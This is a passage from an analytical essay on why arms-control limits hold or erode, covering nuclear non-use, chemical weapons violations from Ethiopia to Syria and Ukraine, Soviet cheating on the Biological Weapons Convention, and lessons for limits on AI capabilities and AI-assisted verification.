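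Leaders' restraint depends on how they expect people to react, and they may be wrong. In experiments in the United States and India, Schwartz found that between 37 and 54 per cent of people supported nuclear use by a foreign country. Support was no lower for an ally's strike than for one by their own government. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, and the scenarios stressed the benefits of a strike, so support for a real attack might be lower. But if the figures are roughly right, Ridgway and others overestimated how isolated the United States would have been. That mistaken belief would have restrained them as well as an accurate one, but only until somebody corrected it.

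### What a new limit could rely on

If moral revulsion is the main reason nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, a limit on AI will start out weaker, because AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Yet even Hiroshima did not produce revulsion immediately. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes a poll from November 1945 in which less than 5 per cent of Americans opposed the bombing. A further 14 per cent would have preferred to demonstrate the bomb on an unpopulated area first. Support for Truman's decision fell from 85 per cent just after the war to about 45 per cent in 2015. A catastrophe involving AI might therefore not produce a taboo quickly, and governments that want a limit soon would need other reasons to keep it.

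Fear of retaliation can support a new limit from the first day, provided each side can detect a breach and punish it. Nuclear weapons' limited military usefulness is a less encouraging explanation for their non-use. If governments refrained from using them in Korea and Vietnam mainly because they could manage without them, they may not give up an AI capability that brings them wealth and power every year.

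Precedent could also support a new limit, but it would be weakest at the beginning. A government that used a nuclear weapon when Johnson spoke in 1964 would have ended 19 years of restraint, whereas Truman would have ended only five in 1950. Schelling asked whether Nixon would have been as impressed by the tradition in 1970 as Johnson was in 1964 if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, and admitted that nobody could know. Their use might have renewed people's horror and strengthened the inhibition, or it might have made the weapons seem like an ordinary way to win a war. Governments that agree on an AI limit would be wise to treat the first few breaches as especially serious, even if they do little harm.

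A new rule could draw moral support from the older norm of civilian immunity, since many people already believe that armies should spare civilians. The risk, as the argument over precise nuclear weapons shows, is that better technology can remove the reason for a rule. If governments forbid AI systems to launch nuclear weapons only because the systems make mistakes, that reason will disappear once AI makes fewer mistakes than human officers. A rule that people must always make the decision would not depend on the error rate.

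## What happened to the chemical weapons ban when it was broken?

Governments have broken the ban on chemical weapons many times since 1925, and few have faced serious consequences. But the ban has survived. Nearly every country now belongs to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments accused of using chemical weapons usually deny it. Enforcement has been weakest where the victims could not retaliate with chemical weapons, or where the chemical also had lawful uses, as chlorine and tear gas do.

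### From the Geneva Protocol to 1945

The 1925 Geneva Protocol followed World War I, in which both sides used gas on a large scale. It banned using gas in war but not making or storing it, and it set up no inspections or penalties. Many countries joined on condition that they could still use gas against an enemy that used it first.

That restraint failed where the victims had no gas of their own. Italy, which had joined the Protocol, used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) notes that leading members of the League of Nations made no effort to punish Italy, and that no Japanese official stood trial in Tokyo after the war for using gas.

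In Europe, both sides had large stocks of gas during the Second World War but did not use it on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly believed the Allies had them too. Fear of retaliation explains less about the Pacific in 1945, when Japan had little ability to retaliate and the United States still did not use gas.

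The political scientist Jeffrey Legro looks instead at the habits of armed forces. Pre-war limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on bombing cities collapsed during the war, while the limit on gas held. Legro argues that armed services pushed to use the weapons that suited their preferred way of fighting, and that most armies disliked gas and prepared badly for it. But armies may have neglected gas partly because the ban made them doubt they would ever use it.

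Richard Price, another political scientist, emphasises the stigma attached to gas. In Horschig and Tezcür's summary of his argument, people came to see gas as a special threat to civilians, although no army had deliberately gassed civilians in the First World War. Stigma may have influenced British and American leaders, but it cannot explain Germany's restraint on the battlefield, because the Nazi government was murdering people in gas chambers at the same time.

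Schelling's "no gas" argument counts against even a small exception, but General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed one in May 1945. After heavy losses on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, he suggested using gas against the last Japanese troops holding out on some islands, which he thought no less humane than using flamethrowers. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) explains the proposal as a conflict between norms. A commander who also feels bound to save his own soldiers' lives may become willing to break a taboo, and whether the state breaks it may depend on how many others see the same conflict. Japan surrendered in August, before the United States had adopted the idea. Marshall's willingness to compare gas with other weapons suggests that the taboo was not absolute even among senior officers of a country that kept the limit.

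### Iraq's war with Iran

Iraq broke the Protocol on a much larger scale. It used mustard gas against Iranian troops from 1983 and nerve agents from 1984. Iraq later told United Nations inspectors that it had used about 19,500 chemical bombs, 54,000 shells and 27,000 rockets by the end of the war in 1988. The CIA estimated that Iran suffered more than 50,000 casualties from these weapons.

Other governments had evidence that Iraq was breaking the ban. Specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed the use of chemical weapons in 1984, and in 1986 they named Iraq as the user. The president of the Security Council then issued a statement condemning Iraq's attacks. But the Council avoided accusing Iraq in its resolutions, which carry more weight. Horschig and Tezcür note that Resolutions 582, 612 and 620 called on both sides to observe the Protocol, although nobody had conclusive evidence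 that Iran was using chemical weapons systematically. They write in a longer academic paper that Resolution 620 described attacks on Iranians as having become "more intense and frequent" but did not accuse Iraq of them.

Even though the line was clear, the United States and several other powers did not want Iran to win, and they cared more about their relations with Iraq than about the ban. The witness model described earlier assumes that each country wants to punish a violator if others will join in, but some of the most important witnesses preferred not to punish Iraq at all.

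On 16 March 1988, Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja with chemical weapons. Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just taken the Kurdish town, which is inside Iraq. Estimates of the dead range from about 3,200 to 5,000, most of them civilians. The Geneva Protocol covered war between its members, so it was debatable whether it applied to a government's attack on its own citizens. That July, Iraq's foreign minister admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons and claimed that Iran had used them first. The Security Council imposed no serious penalty on Iraq.

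The war nevertheless helped produce a stronger ban. Western governments found that their own companies had sold Iraq some of the ingredients, and in 1985 they began to coordinate export controls. In January 1989, less than a year after Halabja, 149 countries met in Paris, condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for a treaty to abolish them, which diplomats in Geneva had been negotiating for years. The end of the Cold War also helped, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making the weapons.

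The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans its members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons in any circumstances. This closed gaps in earlier rules, which had allowed retaliation with chemical weapons and left it unclear whether a state could use them on its own territory. The Convention also created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. The Convention has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

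### Obama's red line

In August 2012, President Barack Obama warned Bashar al-Assad's government, which was fighting a civil war in Syria, that the red line was seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons "moving around or being utilized". International law set the limit for most countries at none, but Obama's threat applied to a vague quantity. By June 2013, American officials had concluded that Syrian forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale and killed 100 to 150 people. Obama responded by promising military support to the rebels. Whether or not Assad was deliberately using salami tactics, the first small attacks had not led to an American attack, the response he had most reason to fear.

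On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area near Damascus. Tezcür and Horschig cite a US government estimate of 1,429 deaths and a British intelligence estimate of at least 350. UN inspectors confirmed within weeks that the rockets had carried sarin but had no authority to say who had fired them.

Obama prepared to bomb Syria. Britain dropped out when its Parliament voted against taking part. *Norms and Norm Contestation* (Orchard and Wiener, 2023) connects that vote with a growing expectation in Britain that Parliament should approve military action. Obama then asked Congress for approval and seemed unlikely to get it. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed to avoid air strikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026) and joined the Convention on 14 September 2013.

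Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which left the country for destruction. The threat of force had failed to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, but it helped make him hand over most of his known stock. Schelling had expected compellence to be harder than deterrence, but here it worked better. Air strikes alone would probably have destroyed less. A serious weakness of the deal was that Assad secretly kept some weapons and could still obtain chlorine.

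Assad's forces began dropping chlorine in 2014. In April 2017, a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack came from. A year later, chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after that. The strikes may have deterred Assad, but by then his forces had also retaken much of the territory where they had been using chemical weapons.

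### Counting the attacks

Counts of chemical attacks in Syria depend on the standard of proof. The largest well-known count comes from the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin. It examined 498 reported incidents, compared witness accounts, videos and other records, and judged 336 of them credible. It attributed about 98 per cent of these to the Syrian government and the rest to Islamic State. About nine in ten of the 336 took place after the Ghouta attack.

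International investigators have attributed far fewer attacks. In each case, the OPCW's fact-finding mission has to establish that somebody probably used a chemical weapon before a separate team looks for the perpetrator.

| Who counted | What it took to be included | Attacks | Attributed to the Syrian government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Public Policy Institute, to 2019 | Credible evidence from several kinds of record | 336 | About 98% |
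| Joint UN and OPCW investigators, 2015–2017 | Enough evidence to name a perpetrator | 6 | 4 |
| OPCW investigators, 2018–January 2026 | "Reasonable grounds" to name a perpetrator | 7 | 6 |

International investigators have attributed ten attacks to the government, about 3 per cent of the institute's total. The institute may have included some doubtful cases, but politics and lack of access also limited the official investigations. After the joint investigators blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in November 2017. In June 2018, the Convention's members voted to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself.

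In the most recent case, investigators took more than nine years to publish their conclusion. A helicopter dropped at least one yellow gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) records that on 21 January 2026 investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the helicopter belonged to the Syrian air force. In the repeated game described at the start, a nine-round delay before any response would raise the weight players must place on the future from 0.5 to about 0.93. Foreign intelligence agencies often knew much sooner, so governments that wanted to respond did not have to wait for the OPCW, but its slowness gave other governments a reason to do nothing.

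In 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller group of members that oversees its work, gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of Syria's rights in the organisation. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, later described the Assad years as "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Chemical weapons watchdog hits reset button in Damascus, following productive meetings* (2025).

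Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors see much more. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared sites and over 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 places and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. At one site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared. Inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they had reported in Syria's declaration since 2014.

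Syria has since begun to destroy what inspectors found. It regained its rights in July 2026, after Qatar's proposal to reinstate them gained 66 co-sponsors (Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) describes as the first such work since 2014. In November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to a report by the Syrian state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

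### Chlorine and tear gas

Most chemical attacks in Syria after 2013 used chlorine, which cities use to treat water. The Convention allows countries to keep chlorine for such purposes but forbids them to use it as a weapon. Whether a stockpile is legal therefore depends on what its owner intends to do with it, which inspectors cannot see. Chlorine also kills fewer people than sarin and leaves less distinctive evidence, so it was easier for Assad to deny and for other governments to overlook. Obama said in 2015 that chlorine "has not been listed as a chemical weapon", although he added that using it as a weapon could break the ban.

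Tear gas also blurs the line. The United States used it heavily in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover non-toxic gases. Tezcür and Horschig note that a UN resolution rejected this reading in 1969. Britain, which had joined the Protocol, still declared in 1970 that it did not cover CS, a common tear gas. The Convention settled part of the argument. It allows police to use riot-control agents but bans the use of these agents "as a method of warfare", a phrase it does not define. A total ban in war is useful in practice because soldiers who are gassed may not know what the gas is and could reply with something deadlier.

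*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) offers a theory about which wording best survives such disputes. A vague rule, such as "no harmful gas", has unclear limits, so each government can choose the reading it prefers. A general rule, such as "no gas of any kind", covers a wide category, including new inventions. Canfil asked 450 national security lawyers to write opinions on an imaginary technology, and varied how new it was, how precisely the treaty was worded and whether their client wanted permission to use it. General wording helped the lawyers agree even when the technology was new and the client strongly wanted permission.

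Canfil compares the Protocol, which is about 350 words long, with the Convention, which is over 200 pages. He argues that the Protocol covered new weapons without amendment, while the Convention had to be amended to deal with novichok, a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because states did contest the Protocol's scope, as in the British and American arguments over tear gas. The Convention also bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so novichok attacks were already illegal before the amendment. The amendment, agreed in 2019, added these agents to the lists that trigger stricter declarations and inspections. A treaty can therefore combine a general ban with detailed lists, provided nobody treats a chemical's absence from the lists as permission to use it.

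### Ukraine and Sudan

Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with riot-control agents or toxic chemicals. In one case, in September 2024, a drone dropped a grenade into a Ukrainian trench. Laboratories approved by the OPCW found CS in samples from the scene, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), but it was Ukraine's own investigation, not the OPCW's, that attributed the grenade to Russia. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the perpetrators to be identified through the OPCW.

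Western intelligence agencies believe that Russian troops use tear gas to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of trenches and then shoot them. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia denies using illegal munitions, and its envoy dismissed the Ukrainian report as based on a fabricated social media post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine and has asked the OPCW to send experts, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026, *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况*).

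The evidence is less complete from Sudan, where the army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. France 24 reported that aircraft dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and on an oil refinery north of Khartoum in September 2024. Former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses for a report published in September 2026. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that the officials found the accounts credible and consistent but could not identify the substance conclusively or establish that it had been a weapon. The Washington Post separately reported on documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions and to chlorine imported for civilian use.

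Sudan denies the allegations. It told the Convention's members in November that a national committee was checking them, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) reports that some members have formally asked Sudan for an explanation and that the OPCW has offered technical help. The United States imposed sanctions in 2025 without waiting for an international finding. Sudan will lose its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in May 2027, but this may be ordinary rotation, since Rwanda will lose its seat then too.

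### Whose victims count?

Horschig and Tezcür think the response to an attack depends heavily on who the victims are. When Russian agents used novichok against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, Western governments expelled dozens of Russian diplomats. But when Amnesty International alleged in 2016 that Sudan had used chemical weapons in Darfur, nobody opened an international investigation, and Sudan later gained a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council.

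Access to evidence could explain part of this difference. Britain controlled the scene in Salisbury and invited the OPCW to help, while in Darfur the accused government controlled the territory. Horschig and Tezcür acknowledge that some of Amnesty's findings needed stronger evidence. The 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny makes a better comparison, because laboratories in several countries confirmed that he had been exposed to novichok. The European Union sanctioned six Russian officials that October, but governments did not expel Russian diplomats en masse as they had after Salisbury. However, Russia had poisoned its own citizen at home, whereas the Salisbury attack took place in Britain and killed a British woman.

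When a limit depends on punishment by third parties, the pattern of which violations they punish may matter more than the cause of that pattern. A government that expects outsiders to ignore a particular group of victims has little reason to fear punishment for attacking that group, however clear the rule is.

### Sincere and insincere norm-holders

Public disapproval of chemical weapons may also be weaker than it appears. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) distinguish sincere norm-holders, who privately oppose using the weapons, from insincere ones, who would support it but fear saying so. The study used list experiments because both groups give the same answer to a direct question.

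In a list experiment, people in one group might see four policies and say only how many they support. People in another group see the same four plus the use of chemical weapons. If the first group supports 2.0 policies on average and the second supports 2.3, about 30 per cent must support using chemical weapons, although no individual has revealed a view. If only 17 per cent say so when asked directly, about 13 per cent are hiding their support.

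Those numbers are invented, but Blair and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind and found that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans hid their real views on chemical weapons. Surveys that compare weapons by asking people directly, like those in the previous section, may therefore overstate moral opposition. Random variation in support for the other policies makes this method's estimates less precise, though.

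Insincere supporters still help to keep a limit as long as they expect others to disapprove of breaking it. But their support is less secure, because it could disappear if they learned how many people secretly agreed with them. Blair and colleagues compare this with the economist Timur Kuran's explanation of why revolutions take people by surprise, which is that citizens who hide their opposition to a government cannot tell how many others are hiding it too.

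### Erosion or survival?

The number of attacks in Syria is the best evidence that the norm has eroded. Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons for years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and two rounds of missile strikes did not threaten his hold on power. The frequent use of tear gas in Ukraine may be more worrying in the long run because it could make one kind of chemical weapon an ordinary part of war between well-armed states.

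Those who think the norm survived point out that violators hide what they do. Denials alone prove little, because a guilty government would deny an attack whether the norm was weak or strong. Governments have also accepted military disadvantages to keep their denials plausible, which is stronger evidence. Syria, for example, mostly used chlorine although it had kept some sarin. Horschig and Tezcür cite Luke O'Brien, who sees the secrecy and limited scale of past attacks as a sign of the norm's force. They reply that this does not explain why other governments did so little once they knew about the attacks.

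The destruction of stockpiles is stronger evidence that the ban survived. In 2023, the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. By then, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in total. The great powers may have found these weapons easy to give up because they had nuclear and precise conventional ones. But the ban gave each power some assurance that the others were giving up theirs too.

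Rivals that could retaliate with chemical weapons usually did not use them against each other, as in Europe during the Second World War. Most large violations were against people who could not retaliate this way, including Ethiopians, Iranians, Kurds and Syrian rebels. In those cases, the ban depended on outsiders, who often had other priorities. A ban on some AI capability might likewise hold between the United States and China, which can each respond to the other, but fail to protect a weaker country from either of them.

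Ukraine is a harder case, because both sides could use tear gas and each accuses the other of doing so. Neither is known to have made a large-scale attack with nerve agents. They may have moved from a limit of "no chemicals" to one of "no nerve agents", which is also a difference in kind. The newer limit would be harder to defend, since many other chemicals are more toxic than tear gas but less toxic than sarin.

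## Can a total ban hold if nobody can check it?

A total ban that nobody can check may discourage states from building a weapon openly, but it will not stop a state that wants the weapon and expects to hide it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Every government understood that the convention forbade this, but none could prove what the Soviets were doing until one of their scientists defected in 1989.

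The standard account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed Soviet scientists and read papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee.

### A limit defined by purpose

Members of the convention promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes (quoted from the National Academies' reprint). They also promise not to have weapons or equipment designed to use such agents in war.

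The limit therefore depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention bans any relevant material unless its owner has a permitted purpose and holds only the types and amounts that fit that purpose. This general wording has the advantage of covering germs nobody has discovered yet, and it is the kind of wording that helped Canfil's lawyers agree about new technology.

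The drawback of defining a ban by purpose is that an inspector can see a germ but not the reason for keeping it. IDSA (2024), an Indian defence research institute, points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose but adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities that inspectors can check. The biological convention has no such lists.

Suppose one in ten suspected sites is making weapons. If inspectors notice something odd at 60 per cent of the weapons sites and 30 per cent of the innocent ones, an odd finding raises the chance that a site is guilty from 10 per cent to only 18 per cent. If the figures were 90 per cent and 1 per cent, it would raise the chance to 91 per cent. Biology is closer to the first case, because vaccine plants and weapons plants use much the same equipment. The owner of a weapons site can also quickly destroy the germs before inspectors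 arrive. The reference article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, who concludes that nobody can verify the convention as accurately and reliably as nuclear treaties.

The convention could have included some inspections. Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), written for the US Congress, recounts that Britain's draft included on-site checks and a ban on research, and that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors. The United States had announced in 1969 that it was giving up biological weapons whatever other countries did, so it had less reason to insist. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological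 Weapons Regime* (2023) describes three existing layers of compliance measures (legally binding, politically binding and voluntary) and calls verification a fourth, "elusive" layer.

### Biopreparat

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. About two years after the signing, the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and made some medicines and vaccines. But its main task was to run a secret weapons programme code-named Ferment, according to CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland.

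Biopreparat worked alongside laboratories in the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a similar total, with five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history, puts the whole workforce at 65,000. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said it employed more than 30,000 of them.

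Some of the most important plants were meant to make weapons only if war seemed close. Leitenberg describes seven or eight that could have begun large-scale production within a year of an order. Until the order came, a visitor might have found little to distinguish them from ordinary factories.

The best early clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a closed military biological facility. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and they kept to that story throughout the 1980s. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow zone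 downwind of the facility.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme from the inside. In March 1990, the United States and Britain privately asked the Soviet government to end it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the Soviets were hiding an offensive programme, but their hosts still denied it.

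Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but according to Leitenberg he did neither. After more defectors came forward, Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain in September 1992 that promised access to its military biological sites. Russian negotiators then stalled, and the talks ended in 1996 without that access. Western aid programmes later opened up the former Biopreparat sites and helped convert them to civilian work. But the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so nobody outside Russia could say whether the weapons work had stopped.

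### Why Moscow cheated

The programme began in 1928. Leitenberg notes that no other country had one then, so it did not start as a response to a rival. By the 1970s, a small group of senior scientists, officers and defence-industry officials kept it going, and they could point to the promise of new genetic methods. The military benefit is less clear. Leitenberg finds that the weapons could have reached Europe and China but, in the United States, only Alaska. They also could not deter an enemy who did not know about them. The programme may have served the organisations that ran it better than it served the country.

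Soviet officials also said they believed the United States was cheating, a belief American agencies had encouraged. After 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was secretly continuing, until other officials found out and stopped the operation in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He added that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it. Those papers date from at least 14 years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence, and his conclusion rests more on the interviews.

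Whatever caused the Soviet suspicion that the United States had a secret programme, the convention gave the United States no way to dispel it. Soviet intelligence never found such a programme, but people who believed in it could assume it was well hidden. Alibek said he had believed in it until he visited sites in the United States in December 1991. Inspections would have helped the United States show that it was complying, as well as exposing Soviet violations.

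The risk of being caught was low. Fifteen years passed between the convention taking effect in 1975 and the first joint protest. If each year from 1975 counts as one round of the repeated game, a state that can cheat unnoticed for 15 rounds will comply only if its weight on the future, *w*, is at least 0.955, compared with 0.5 if its rival notices at once. A patient government might meet even that condition if it were sure that its rival would eventually find out, but Moscow had good reason to hope that nobody ever would.

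The Soviet Union also had little to lose by cheating. The United States had given up its weapons unconditionally and was not threatening to rebuild them if the Soviets broke the ban, so the usual basis for reciprocal restraint was missing.

### Why other governments were slow to act

Before 1989, Western governments had suspicions but no proof. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so the story about contaminated meat was plausible, even to Meselson at first. Satellites could photograph a building but not show what its staff were working on. In 1981, the United States damaged its own credibility by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia. Much of the physical evidence, a yellow residue on leaves, turned out to be bee droppings.

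After Pasechnik's defection, lack of proof was no longer the main obstacle to enforcing the ban. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which American and British leaders or officials privately pressed the Soviet government to close the programme, without success. They probably did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was negotiating over German reunification and facing hard-liners at home. As with Iraq's use of gas, other governments cared about the ban but gave another goal priority.

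### Clear in words, invisible in practice

A bright line must be both clear and detectable, so simple wording alone does not make a total ban a bright line. A limit is clear if the parties agree on what would break it, and detectable if they can find out when someone has broken it. A ban on nuclear explosions above ground is both. The ban on biological weapons was clear enough that no Soviet official ever argued that Biopreparat's weapons work was legal, but other states could not see the work. China's island-building in the South China Sea was detectable, since satellites photographed each stage, but governments disagreed about whether China was entitled to build there.

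Detecting a breach takes access, records or informants, however clearly the limit is written. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than any arms treaty provides, and they still needed four years to get Iraq to admit it had made biological weapons. Trade records helped them most, by showing that Iraq had imported far more of one laboratory supply than its hospitals could have used.

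A large programme is more likely to produce an informant. Suppose each person who knows the secret has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in any year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one reveals it within 15 years is about 78 per cent. With 50, it is about 7 per cent. Biopreparat was enormous and still kept its secret for about 15 years, which is discouraging for any ban that a small team could break.

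Defining a limit by purpose can also make it less clear what the limit covers. In 2001, The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered this legal, while critics pointed out that the convention bans such devices without an exception for defence. A ban on AI systems meant for cyberattacks would face both difficulties, since the same model can find a software flaw in order to fix it or to exploit it.

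### Did the ban still do some good?

Supporters of the convention reply that it still helped limit the spread and acceptance of biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that the weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. No government now openly claims a right to have them. Even the Soviet violation may have done less harm because it was secret. A government that denies having a weapon cannot easily sell it or share it with allies, and Leitenberg reports that virtually no proliferation seems to have come from the Soviet programme.

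It is hard to say how much of this the convention achieved. Many armed forces considered germ weapons slow, unpredictable and dangerous to their own troops, and the United States gave them up more than two years before the signing. The convention offered very little protection against states that strongly wanted such weapons. South Africa ran a secret programme in the 1980s although it belonged to the convention, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified it, did the same. The convention probably did most to discourage states with only a mild interest, because an open programme would have brought them international criticism for little military gain.

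### Verification talks and the AI proposal

Negotiators spent years in the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Talks about verification then largely stopped until 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention.

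By February 2026, the members agreed that they should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about what it should consider. Some governments insist that only legally binding measures can work, while others want to look at voluntary ones too. The United States wanted verification to cover only the core duties not to have biological weapons and to destroy existing ones. Other countries also wanted to check whether members were sharing biological technology for peaceful use, as the convention requires. By late August, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text of their report. But the group works by consensus, so any member can block agreement. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions.

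The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree that week, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports. Even if they do, their report goes to a review conference in 2027, which would only start the new discussions on verification. The conference after that is not due until 2032.

President Trump raised hopes of a faster route in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Few details followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes an American presentation in Geneva that December, where officials suggested using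 AI to help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. A senior official said that AI might eventually support verification, but he did not mention AI when he returned to verification at the end of his speech.

Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be, but that none expects it to solve the problem alone, because it would have the same difficulty telling medicine from weapons. Rare violations are also hard to find without raising many false alarms. Suppose an AI system scans trade records, publications and satellite images for 10,000 laboratories, five of which are making weapons. If it flags 90 per cent of the guilty ones and 1 per cent of the others, it will raise about 104 alarms, of which only four or five will be real. That would still be useful, since inspectors could visit 104 sites far more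 easily than 10,000, but members would first have to give somebody the right to visit.

Rival governments would also have to accept the system's results, and Russia is unlikely to accept an American model's finding against a Russian laboratory. At the Geneva presentation, an NGO representative asked how the United States would keep other countries' confidence in such a system, and the officials avoided the question.

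## Have numerical arms limits lasted less well than outright bans?

Outright bans have usually stayed in force longer than numerical limits, but it is not clear that states have complied with them better. The main numerical treaties between great powers mostly lasted about 15 years and ended through lawful expiry or withdrawal. The Soviet biological weapons programme and Russia's development of a missile forbidden by a 1987 treaty were two of the most serious secret violations, and both broke bans. Governments have tended to ban weapons they could do without and to limit the numbers of those they valued most, which makes the two kinds of treaty hard to compare. The best evidence for simple bans comes from treaties that combined a ban with a numerical limit, because some governments obeyed the ban while evading the numerical limit.

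### Battleships and cruisers

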